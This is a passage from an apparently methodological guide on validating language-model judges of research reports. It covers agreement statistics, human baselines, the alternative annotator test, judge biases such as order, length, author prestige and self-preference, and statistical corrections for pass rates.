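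400 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 211

independent ones, and the interval is 80–90%. If each report's four verdicts were always all right or all wrong, the editor would be back to 100 observations.

The editor doesn't have to estimate that correlation. A procedure called the bootstrap allows for it automatically, as long as it resamples whole reports:

1. Draw 100 reports at random from the 100 in the validation set, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and about 37 will not appear at all.
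2. Keep all the human and automated verdicts on each drawn report together.
3. Calculate agreement, kappa or any other measure for this new set.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

*Whose Safety?* uses 2,000 resamples and draws them separately within each part of its sample. An editor who deliberately added weak reports should also resample weak and strong reports separately, so that every resample has the same mix. To compare two judge models, the editor should calculate both models' figures on the same resampled reports. An unusually difficult set of reports then affects both models' figures, so the difference between them is less noisy. This is the paired method that He and colleagues use for their groups of annotators.

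These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of reports. Klein describes Gwet's method for adding the uncertainty from the choice of raters, which earlier work had mostly neglected. The method recalculates agreement with each rater left out in turn and measures how much the result changes, so it needs at least three raters. If one of the editor's three researchers is unusually strict about what counts as a repeatable method, that strictness affects all 2,000 resamples. A narrow interval would then show only that the judge model agrees to a similar extent with the same three people on other reports.

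## Deciding whether the agreement is good enough

Suppose the editor's judge model has a kappa of 0.60 with the researchers on whether the evidence supports the main claim. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The editor can't decide from that label whether to use the model. Liu and colleagues, who applied the scale to school science questions, call the choice of threshold "rather arbitrary".

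The editor learns more by comparing the model's kappa with the kappa between two researchers on the same reports. If the researchers reach 0.58 with each other, the model agrees with them about as well as a colleague would, but if they reach 0.85, it is missing something that people can see. Foltz (2012) describes this comparison as the most common benchmark for automated scoring.

### What the human baseline can show

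Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made the comparison using 14 published political science studies. They took one yes/no question from each, such as whether a text concerns taxes, and drew 100 texts per study. The three of them, all doctoral students, and thirteen language models then labelled every text using the same written instructions. The table shows average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

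| Studies | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed less with people on the studies and individual texts where people agreed less with one another. When two people gave the same label, the models matched the third person 89% of the time in the first group of studies and 81% in the second. When the two disagreed, this fell to about 65% in both groups. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, the third must agree with one of them, so a model that copied one of the three at random would match the third person 67% of the time.

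Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, and that researchers should not automatically count it as model error. Hard texts on which people and models both make mistakes could produce the same pattern. But in the one study where the team rewrote the instructions to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models also reached 0.54 to 0.64, though two small ones got worse.

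The human baseline in this study is probably too low. The three coders had no training or pilot round and did not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did, so a model could look better than people or only equal to them, depending on which people set the baseline.

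A model's agreement with human reviewers also means little when the reviewers barely agree with each other. On whether a text used emotive rhetoric, the three coders had an alpha of −0.02, about what chance would produce. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the testing organisation ETS, treats a human reliability of around 0.30 or less as a sign that raters may not be using the rubric properly. When reliability is this low, the editor should rewrite the criterion and collect new human judgments before testing any model.

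### When beating human agreement means little

Developers often measure how well a model agrees with the average of two people's scores, then compare that with how well the two people agree. This makes the test easier for the model, because an average contains less random error than a single person's score. Uto (2026) calculates the size of this advantage in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*

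Uto treats each person's score as a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of raters would give. Suppose true differences between works account for 70% of the variance in one person's scores and error for 30%. Averaging two people halves the error variance to 15%, so the true share of the average is 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82. The expected weighted kappas are then approximately:

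| Comparison | Calculation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A model as accurate as one person, with the average of two people | √(0.70 × 0.82) | 0.76 |
| A perfect model, with the average of two people | √0.82 | 0.91 |

A model that scores 0.73 against the average is less accurate than a single person, even though its score is higher than the human–human figure of 0.70. In Uto's simulations, the gap between these two measures widens as people become less consistent. When human–human kappa was 0.48, a model as accurate as one person would be expected to score 0.56 against the average, and a perfect model 0.81.

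The editor can avoid the problem by comparing the model with one researcher at a time, just as the researchers are compared with each other. Uto's calculation also assumes that people's errors are unrelated. If every rater gives long essays too much credit, that shared error becomes part of the "true" score, and a model that is perfect in Uto's sense would reproduce it.

### The 0.70 rule and its critics

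Testing organisations had to decide when to trust automated scores long before language models could follow a rubric. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), proposed guidelines for using such scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. Three of their thresholds became common practice:

- The weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores is at least 0.70.
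- That figure is no more than 0.10 below the figure for two people.
- The average automated and human scores differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

Each threshold can catch a problem that the others miss. If two people agree with each other at 0.85 and the automated reviewer agrees with people at 0.72, it passes the first threshold but fails the second. An automated reviewer that scores every report one level too high can have a weighted kappa of 0.71 and still fail the third, because its average score may be 0.89 standard deviations too high.

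The reason for choosing 0.70 is fairly weak. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that at a correlation of 0.70, automated scores account for about half of the variance in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The only reason they mention for the limits of 0.10 and 0.15 is wide use. None of these figures comes from measuring how much a larger error would harm a test taker.

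ETS now says that the 0.70 threshold is "not immutable". In its guide, ETS defends the number on the grounds that testers often require the same reliability of human raters, and that similar rules seem to have prevented serious problems in practice. But it also notes that weighted kappa tends to be lower on short scales, so the threshold is harder to meet for a question worth 0 to 2 points than for one worth 0 to 6. It recommends using thresholds as checkpoints within a wider evaluation. Williamson and colleagues had also asked for other evidence, such as whether the scores relate to independent measures of the same skill and how they affect different groups of test takers.

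### Measuring the reduction in error

A further criticism is that kappa penalises a model for the noise in human scores. ETS researchers therefore proposed measuring how well automated scores predict the true score, meaning the average that many human raters would give. Their measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error. With made-up numbers, the editor could calculate it as follows:

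1. The automated score and one researcher's score differ by an average squared amount of 0.7.
2. Two researchers' scores for the same report differ by an average squared amount of 0.8. Each person contributes half of that, so one person's error variance is 0.4.
3. Subtracting this leaves 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the automated score's error against the true score.
4. The variance of the true scores is 1.0, which is also the error from giving every report the average score. The reduction in error is 1 − 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.70.

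ETS's guide suggests a value above 0.95 when automated scores directly replace human ones, and treats a value below 0.70 as very limited evidence of accuracy. Between those values, the threshold depends on how much other evidence supports the scores, how the test uses them, and how much damage an error could do. The guide's two case studies set thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80. The guide also advises everyone involved to agree on the threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody chooses one because the model passes it.

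Casabianca and colleagues tested what different values mean for test takers. They took one question from an English test for schoolchildren, deliberately made its automated scores worse in several ways, and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. The table shows how many pupils kept the overall performance level that human scoring gave them.

| Change to the automated scores | Reduction in error | Same level, 32 questions | Same level, 16 questions |
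|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Wider spread | 0.68 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Every score raised | 0.66 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Random noise added | 0.53 | 97.3% | 90.5% |

Raising the scores and widening their spread gave almost the same reduction in error. But on the shorter test, raising them changed the level of 7.8% of pupils, while widening the spread changed only 1.3%. The new measure alone therefore isn't enough to base the decision on either. The damage was also greater on the shorter test, where the question supplied 8.7% of the points, than on the longer one, where it supplied 4.7%. The editor's verdict on the main claim may decide whether a report is accepted, so it needs to be more accurate than a score for one question among 32.

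Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 but a reduction in error of only 0.25. By the standard formulas, a weighted kappa of 0.86 implies a reduction of at least 0.43 when both are computed on the same scores and answers, so the two figures probably come from different samples or were rounded differently. The example is more a reason to check the data behind each measure than to distrust kappa.

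### The alternative annotator test

Instead of setting a threshold for kappa, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a model represents a group of people as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 works. With researchers A, B and C, it goes like this:

1. Leave out A. For each report, find the share of the other two who gave the same verdict as A, and the share who gave the same verdict as the model.
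2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance for the cost of human work from A's figure. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the model wins against A.
4. Do the same for B and C, and correct for having run three tests, since each extra test is another chance of a lucky win.
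5. Count the wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the three researchers, A, B and C, and the model each judge the same 100 reports as "met" or "not met". The researchers are unanimous on 69 reports, and the model's judgement differs from theirs on 14 of those. On the other 31, one researcher is outvoted. The model's judgement matches the majority's on 14 of the reports where A is outvoted, 8 of those where B is outvoted and 3 of those where C is outvoted.

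The model does worse than the person left out only on the 14 reports where it contradicts all three people, so it is at least as close to the remaining pair on 86% of reports, whoever is left out. It does better than A on 14 reports, so A is at least as close to the other two people as the model is on 86%. The same calculation gives 92% for B and 97% for C. The last three columns show the p-values for different cost allowances.

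| Person left out | Model at least as close | Person at least as close | Allowance 0.20 | Allowance 0.15 | Allowance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 86% | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| B | 86% | 92% | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| C | 86% | 97% | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| **Wins after correction** | | | **3 of 3** | **1 of 3** | **0 of 3** |

Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which works for tests that share data. For three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. With an allowance of 0.15, the model's result against B has a p-value of 0.029. Without the correction, this would count as a second win and the model would pass, but with it the model has only one win and fails.

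The cost allowance sets how much worse than a person the model may be. With an allowance of 0.20 and a large enough sample, the model can win even if its rate of being at least as close is up to 20 percentage points below the person's. A model that passes is therefore good enough given what it saves, but it may still be worse than a person.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.20 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.10 when they are crowd workers. The model in the example passes if the editor calls the researchers experts and fails if the editor calls them skilled annotators, even though their verdicts are the same. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models from 2024 or earlier, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with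 one above 0.30.

The allowance is larger for experts because they are more expensive and more reliable. But people often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. The editor should choose the allowance before collecting the verdicts.

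Recruiting careless people would also make the test easier, because a model can more easily outdo a careless member at matching the group. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the people agree with each other and, when that agreement is low, to use more works and an allowance of no more than 0.10.

Rare faults are a bigger problem for the editor. Suppose one report in 100 cites an invented source, all three researchers notice it, and the model never flags any source. The model loses on one report and ties on 99, so it passes easily with any of the suggested allowances. Calderon and colleagues found something similar on a dataset of summaries, where Mistral 7B had the best average result of six models although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with people's. On one of the four qualities, people gave the top mark 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model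 that gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare verdicts more weight, but the editor should still count the invented sources that the model misses.

### Agreement and validity

All of these methods measure how closely the automated reviewer matches people. They don't measure validity, which is whether the scores reflect the quality that the editor cares about. Agreement and validity can each be high or low, which gives four possible cases.

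| Case | Example | Agreement | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | The evidence supports the claim, and everyone passes it | High | Other clinics repeat the study and get similar results |
| The same feature misleads both | Confident prose hides the lack of a comparison group | High | Planted errors in polished and plain versions of a report |
| People are wrong and the reviewer is right | The reviewer notices that the percentages do not match the table | Low | A recalculation, or a new expert who does not know which verdict is the model's |
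| The rubric misses the quality in question | Patients keep appointments they no longer need, so the reminders help nobody | High | Later outcomes, or independent measures of patients' health |

Agreement is high in three of the four cases, including two in which the reviewer would lead the editor to a bad decision. It is low in the other case, where the reviewer improves on the researchers. A higher kappa therefore does not always mean a better reviewer.

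Planting errors is the quickest way to detect a shared mistake, because the editor knows the right answer without relying on anyone's judgment. The editor could remove the comparison group from ten sound reports, then prepare a polished and a plain version of each. If both the researchers and the judge model miss the fault more often in the polished versions, they agree partly because the prose influences both. Testing organisations have long known that agreement on ordinary work doesn't rule out such failures. ETS conceded its critics' point that "clever nonsense" could fool its essay scorer, e-rater, even though e-rater's scores agreed well with people's.

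When the researchers and the model disagree about something easy to check, the editor can look at the table or search for the source. For questions that are harder to check, another expert can judge the disputed cases, seeing the two verdicts in random order without being told who gave which. The editor should also include some cases where the model and the researchers agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

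A quality missing from the rubric is harder to find, because following the rubric more carefully doesn't reveal it, so testing researchers look for measures from outside the test. *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks Against Nontest Indicators* compared scores on an English test with indicators of writing ability from outside it. Human and automated scores both correlated moderately with these indicators, with few differences between the two. This is better evidence for the automated scores than agreement with human scores alone, because the indicators did not come from the same rating process. But the correlations were only moderate, so both kinds of score may miss some of the same qualities of writing.

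Scores may also reflect different qualities in different circumstances. Barkaoui and Woodworth studied 192 essays by 48 learners of English, written before and after a period of study. The relationship between e-rater's scores and human ratings of some writing features varied with the type of task and tended to be stronger in the later essays. So an editor who validates an automated reviewer on clinical trials can't assume its scores mean the same thing for surveys.

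Later outcomes also have drawbacks, because they arrive slowly and depend on much besides quality. A clinic may adopt text reminders because they are cheap, and a sound study may attract no attention. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations, and it is hard to tell how much of that was due to poor reviewing and how much to the weakness of citations as a measure. Outcomes are most useful when they bear directly on the criterion, as when a study is repeated to check whether its claim holds.

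### Whether human agreement should be the target

The best argument for aiming for agreement with human reviewers is that some qualities have no standard outside informed human judgment. A report is clear if competent readers find it clear, and a model that rates it unclear is wrong. Requiring agreement also restrains developers, who could otherwise claim that the model was right and the people were wrong in every disagreement, and nobody could disprove this until much later. Casabianca and colleagues add that evidence supporting human scores may not apply to automated scores that differ notably from them. For example, if a university has found that human essay marks predict its students' later work, it can rely on that finding for automated marks only if they are very close to the human marks.

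The best argument against using human agreement as the target is that a reviewer that copies people will copy their mistakes. ETS lists several faults in human raters, including halo effects, in which one good characteristic raises the score for the whole essay, and stereotypes about groups of test takers. A model loses credit whenever it avoids these faults and disagrees with the human raters as a result. The problem grows as models improve, because the model will be right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

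These arguments depend partly on whether human errors are random or shared. ETS's guide assumes that human errors are usually unrelated to other characteristics of the work or the test taker, while a model's errors may be related to them. If human errors are random in this way, averaging several people's scores removes most of the error and produces a good target. But halo effects and stereotypes bias many raters in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove these errors, and asking ten researchers instead of three would only make the editor more confident in a biased label.

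The argument against using human agreement as the standard seems decisive for facts that somebody can check. For invented sources, the reference label should come from a search for the source, even if all three researchers thought it looked real. The argument for human agreement is stronger for clarity, where the researchers' judgment is close to what the editor wants to measure. Deciding whether the evidence supports the main claim involves both checkable facts and expert judgment. The editor can directly check the arithmetic and whether there is a comparison group, but needs several experts to judge whether the patients in the two groups were similar enough.

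## Finding systematic errors and correcting for them

An automated reviewer can agree closely with human reviewers and still favour one kind of work. Suppose human reviewers judge 50 polished reports and 50 plain ones, and pass equal numbers of each. The automated reviewer gives the same verdicts, except that it passes five faulty polished reports and fails five sound plain ones. It agrees with the human reviewers on 90% of the reports, but passes ten more polished reports than plain ones.

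| | Polished | Plain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers pass | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| Automated reviewer passes | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A polished report has an 80% chance of passing and a plain one only 60%, even though kappa is 0.76, the overall pass rate is exactly right, and agreement is the same for both kinds. To notice this, the editor has to count wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each kind.

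That count cannot show that polish is the cause, because polished reports may differ in other ways, such as coming from larger clinics. A better test is to change only one feature of a report and compare the verdicts on the original and the changed version.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some verdicts would change even if the editor sent the same report twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) account for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by also repeating each original request. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after an edit and 4 in 100 change on a repeat, the excess is 8 in 100.

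Seven language models judged pairs of chatbot answers, one better than the other, with one change made at a time. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for five models from 2026 and for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the last row the verdict should change, so the figure is the number of flaws the model missed.

| Change | Five models of 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 1 to 6 | 37 |
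| Pad the worse answer | 0 to 3 | 16 |
| Pad the better answer | 10 to 19 | 7 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 29 to 38 | 17 |
| Credit the worse answer to a strong model and the better one to a weak model | 1 to 6 | 10 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 26 to 35 | 7 |
| Turn the better answer's reasoning into nonsense | 2 to 10 | 35 |

These are comparisons between short answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a model judges one report at a time.

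### Order and length

To test for order effects, the editor shows each pair of reports in both orders and counts how often the preferred report changes. Order hardly affects the newest models in the table, and in the TASTE benchmark Claude Fable 5 changed its preference no more often when the order was swapped than when the same comparison was repeated. Other studies found far larger effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Depending on the model, 24% to 53% of the preferences reversed when the summaries were swapped.

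The choice of model explains part of this range. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 12.5 points for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped, and on 794 of them it had chosen whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on only 142 pairs from the same collection and had a much weaker preference for either position.

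The order within a rubric can also matter when a model scores works against it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed order to rankings made with a balanced mixture of orders. The top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge model in the study.

Telling the model to ignore the order does not reliably remove order bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability for each answer without writing any text. All eight had an order bias, with an excess of 8 to 24, even though the instructions told them to ignore the order. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias by construction, because each answer appears once in each position, but it doubles the cost.

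To test for length bias, the editor adds sentences that repeat what a report has already said. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, but all five of the 2026 models marked them down. A test that pads only the worse answer would make the new models look almost unbiased, because marking down the worse answer leaves the verdict correct. The editor should therefore pad both strong and weak reports.

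Whether a reviewer should mark a report down for padding depends on the rubric. If the rubric has a criterion for concision, the reviewer should mark the report down on that criterion, but padding should not change the verdict on whether the evidence supports the main claim. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias by the correlation between length and score. This correlation cannot distinguish bias from correct scoring, because a longer report may also contain more evidence.

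### Style and author names

Emotional tone had the largest effect in the table. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. The 2026 models chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was the one rewritten.

That probably overstates how much style affects the verdict on a research report. The answers in each pair were both correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, which an angry rewrite can damage. No people judged the rewritten answers, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. For a more useful test, the editor could have a colleague rewrite ten reports in plainer English and ten in more formal English, then have a second colleague confirm that every number and claim is still there.

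The editor tests for the effect of names by sending the same report with different author lines. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, did this with GPT-4o-mini and ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They combined 40 invented names with four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university in the same state as each. Showing any author line lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effects of prestige on rejection were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

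GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and all ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*, so the study provides little evidence about how a current model would treat a borderline paper. Removing names is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

### Planted errors

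Planted errors can expose mistakes that the automated reviewer shares with human reviewers. They also test whether the automated reviewer reacts when it should, and the editor measures this by counting how many planted errors the reviewer finds.

The 2026 models missed only 2% to 10% of the flaws in the table's last row, but those flaws were obvious. One rewritten answer used unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale to explain the price of a pen. A wrong denominator in a dental report is much harder to spot, so these miss rates are better treated as a minimum.

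The results for invented citations are more encouraging for the editor's penalty criterion. The 2026 models chose an answer less often when it included an invented citation, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it more often. However, Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of the citations were implausible, and that nobody has tested whether the same models also penalize answers with real citations. The editor should therefore add genuine sources to some reports as well, because a reviewer that distrusts every citation would catch all the invented ones but be useless for this criterion.

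### The judge model's own family

More authors now draft with language models, so the judge model may be reading text by itself or a close relative. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for favouritism with criteria that a computer program can check, such as "no commas". They took the criteria that a text really fails and measured how often the judge model passed them anyway:

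self-preference ratio = wrong-pass rate on its own texts / wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' texts

A lenient judge model that wrongly passes 30% of failures, whether its own or other models', has a ratio of 1. If it wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models', the ratio is 1.5.

On a programming benchmark with 5,685 tests, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, yet its ratio was 20. The remaining mistakes in a strong model's programs may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared programs of similar difficulty. The ratio was then between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. Most of the other eleven models had ratios between 1 and about 2. With so few wrong verdicts, even a ratio of 20 can have little effect on an average score.

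The effect on scores was clearer on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for how strictly it graded overall. The small Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers nearly 11 points higher than the panel did, while two Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The panel was the only reference, so people might have agreed with GPT-5 or Gemma in some of these cases.

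Self-preference was stronger on criteria that penalise a fault, as the editor's criterion for invented sources does. It was also slightly stronger when the judge model received one criterion at a time, although separate calls otherwise help with single verdicts. A majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

The editor should test for order effects before testing for family preference, because an order effect can look like extreme favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel of only Gemma models disagreed with a panel balanced across families on 58% of comparisons. However, a tendency to choose the first answer explained about 88% of Gemma's choices when the answers were shown in a single order.

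### Two corrections for a pass rate

Good design can remove order effects and hide names, but the automated reviewer will usually still be too lenient towards faulty reports. If the editor only wants to know what share of a batch meets the standard, a sample of human verdicts can be used to correct the automated estimate.

Of the 100 mostly sound reports on which kappa was 0.32, the researcher passed 85 and the automated reviewer passed 90. The automated reviewer passed 80 of the 85 reports the researcher judged sound, so its sensitivity is 80/85, or 94.1%. It failed 5 of the 15 the researcher judged faulty, so its specificity is 5/15, or 33.3%. Low specificity is common in automated reviewers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that GPT-5-mini overrated conference papers that people had rated low, and that its ratings were closer to people's on the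 better papers.

The reviewer then passes 92% of a new batch of 1,000 reports. The editor wants to know what share the researcher would pass, which is *t* in the formulas below.

The first method starts from where the reviewer's passes come from. Some are sound reports that it rightly passed and the rest are faulty ones that it wrongly passed:

reviewer's pass rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

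Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (reviewer's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.92 + 0.333 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.333 − 1) = 0.923

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

The second method starts from an identity. The true pass rate is the reviewer's pass rate minus the reviewer's excess, meaning the number of points by which it passes too many:

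*t* = reviewer's pass rate − (reviewer's pass rate − *t*)

Nobody knows the bracket for the new batch, so the editor uses its value in the labelled sample, which is 90% − 85%, or 5 points:

*t* = 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many automated verdicts with a few human ones.

### Why 92.3% and 87% differ

Both formulas give 85% when the reviewer passes 90%. They give different results when its pass rate rises to 92%, because they treat the two extra points differently.

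The first correction assumes that the reviewer's error rates are stable, so that it still passes 94.1% of sound reports and 66.7% of faulty ones. Its pass rate can then vary by only 27.5 points, from 66.7% when every report is faulty to 94.1% when every report is sound. Each point in the pass rate therefore corresponds to 1/0.275, or 3.6 points, in the true share of sound reports, and a two-point rise increases the estimate by 7.3 points. If the reviewer passed 95%, the formula would give 103%, which is impossible and would suggest that the error rates had changed.

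The second assumes that the labelled sample represents the new batch, including its mix of sound and faulty reports, so the excess stays at 5 points. Under the first assumption, the excess would shrink in a batch with fewer faulty reports, because the reviewer would have fewer chances to pass one wrongly. At a true pass rate of 92.3%, the excess would be slightly negative.

If the sample really does represent the batch, the rise from 90% to 92% is mostly luck, and the estimate should move even less than two points. The researcher passed 80 of the 90 reports that the reviewer passed and 5 of the 10 that it failed. Applying those shares to the new batch gives

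0.92 × 80/90 + 0.08 × 5/10 = 0.858

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that translating verdicts in this way gives the most precise estimate when the labelled works are a random sample. For pass/fail verdicts, this method is practically the same as a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which uses the data to set how much weight to give the automated reviewer's verdicts.

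All these estimates start from the researcher's 85% and add some multiple of the two-point rise.

| Method | Multiple of the rise | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's 100 verdicts alone | 0 | 85% | 78–92% |
| Translating each verdict | 0.39 | 85.8% | 79–92% |
| Subtracting the average excess | 1 | 87% | 79–95% |
| Correcting for known error rates | 3.6 | 92.3% | 73–100% |

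Without correction, the reviewer's verdicts give an interval of 90–94%, which looks far more precise than any of these because it doesn't account for the reviewer's errors.

The table also shows how little a weak judge model can help. Subtracting the average excess gives a wider interval than ignoring the automated reviewer. Even the best method narrows the interval only about as much as 11 more human verdicts would, although the automated reviewer has judged 1,000 reports.

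### What the newer studies find

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the first estimate. For a batch of *n* works, with *a* satisfactory and *b* unsatisfactory works in the labelled sample, and *p* for the reviewer's pass rate, it is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*a* + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*b* ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Using the judge model to score more reports shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and when the judge model is weak, the denominator magnifies all three. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the average excess instead gives a lower variance in large samples, provided that the sample is representative and the judge model is imperfect but better than chance.

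They also compared the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide when they corrected for error rates, 35 to 44 when they subtracted the average excess, and 27 to 30 with the tuned methods. The usual formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the labeled votes alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

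For the first correction, Lee and colleagues work out when a labelled sample plus unlimited automated verdicts does better than the same number of human verdicts alone. If the judge model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, adding automated verdicts helps if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judge models they tested on chatbot votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

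The mix of labelled works matters too. When both error rates are low, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately this ratio:

unsatisfactory / satisfactory = (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − spec) / (1 − sens))

For a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes half the batch, the ratio of unsatisfactory to satisfactory labels is 1.7, so 200 labels should cover about 127 unsatisfactory works and 73 satisfactory ones. The paper suggests first labelling about ten of each to get rough error rates.

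The editor doesn't know which reports are faulty until somebody has read them. Choosing reports that the automated reviewer failed would distort the error rates, because the sample would contain too many of its fails. Reports that people rejected earlier are a better source of faulty reports. A deliberately unbalanced sample also invalidates the second method, unless the editor reweights the reports to their usual proportions.

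The two papers' corrections suit different situations. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the error rates fixed and set the true pass rate at 50% in the new batch, while varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. Only the correction for known error rates stayed unbiased, so it suits an editor who has to reuse last year's labels on a batch of different quality. An editor who can have people read a random sample of the new batch should do that and use the tuned method, which remains valid even if the reviewer's error rates have changed.

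### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing one set of error rates is most dangerous when an editor compares two AI systems. Suppose systems A and B both write sound reports 60% of the time. The reviewer has 90% sensitivity for both, but its specificity is 60% for A and 50% for B, whose faulty reports are more fluent. It therefore passes 70% of A's reports and 74% of B's. If the editor corrects both figures with A's error rates, the results are 60% for A and 68% for B, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 8.

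Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with any method that shares one set of labels between systems, and that it gets worse as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference with Mistral Large as the judge.

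| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Known error rates, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Known error rates, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Only the last method got the direction of the difference right, and it still overstated the size. Mistral Large was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

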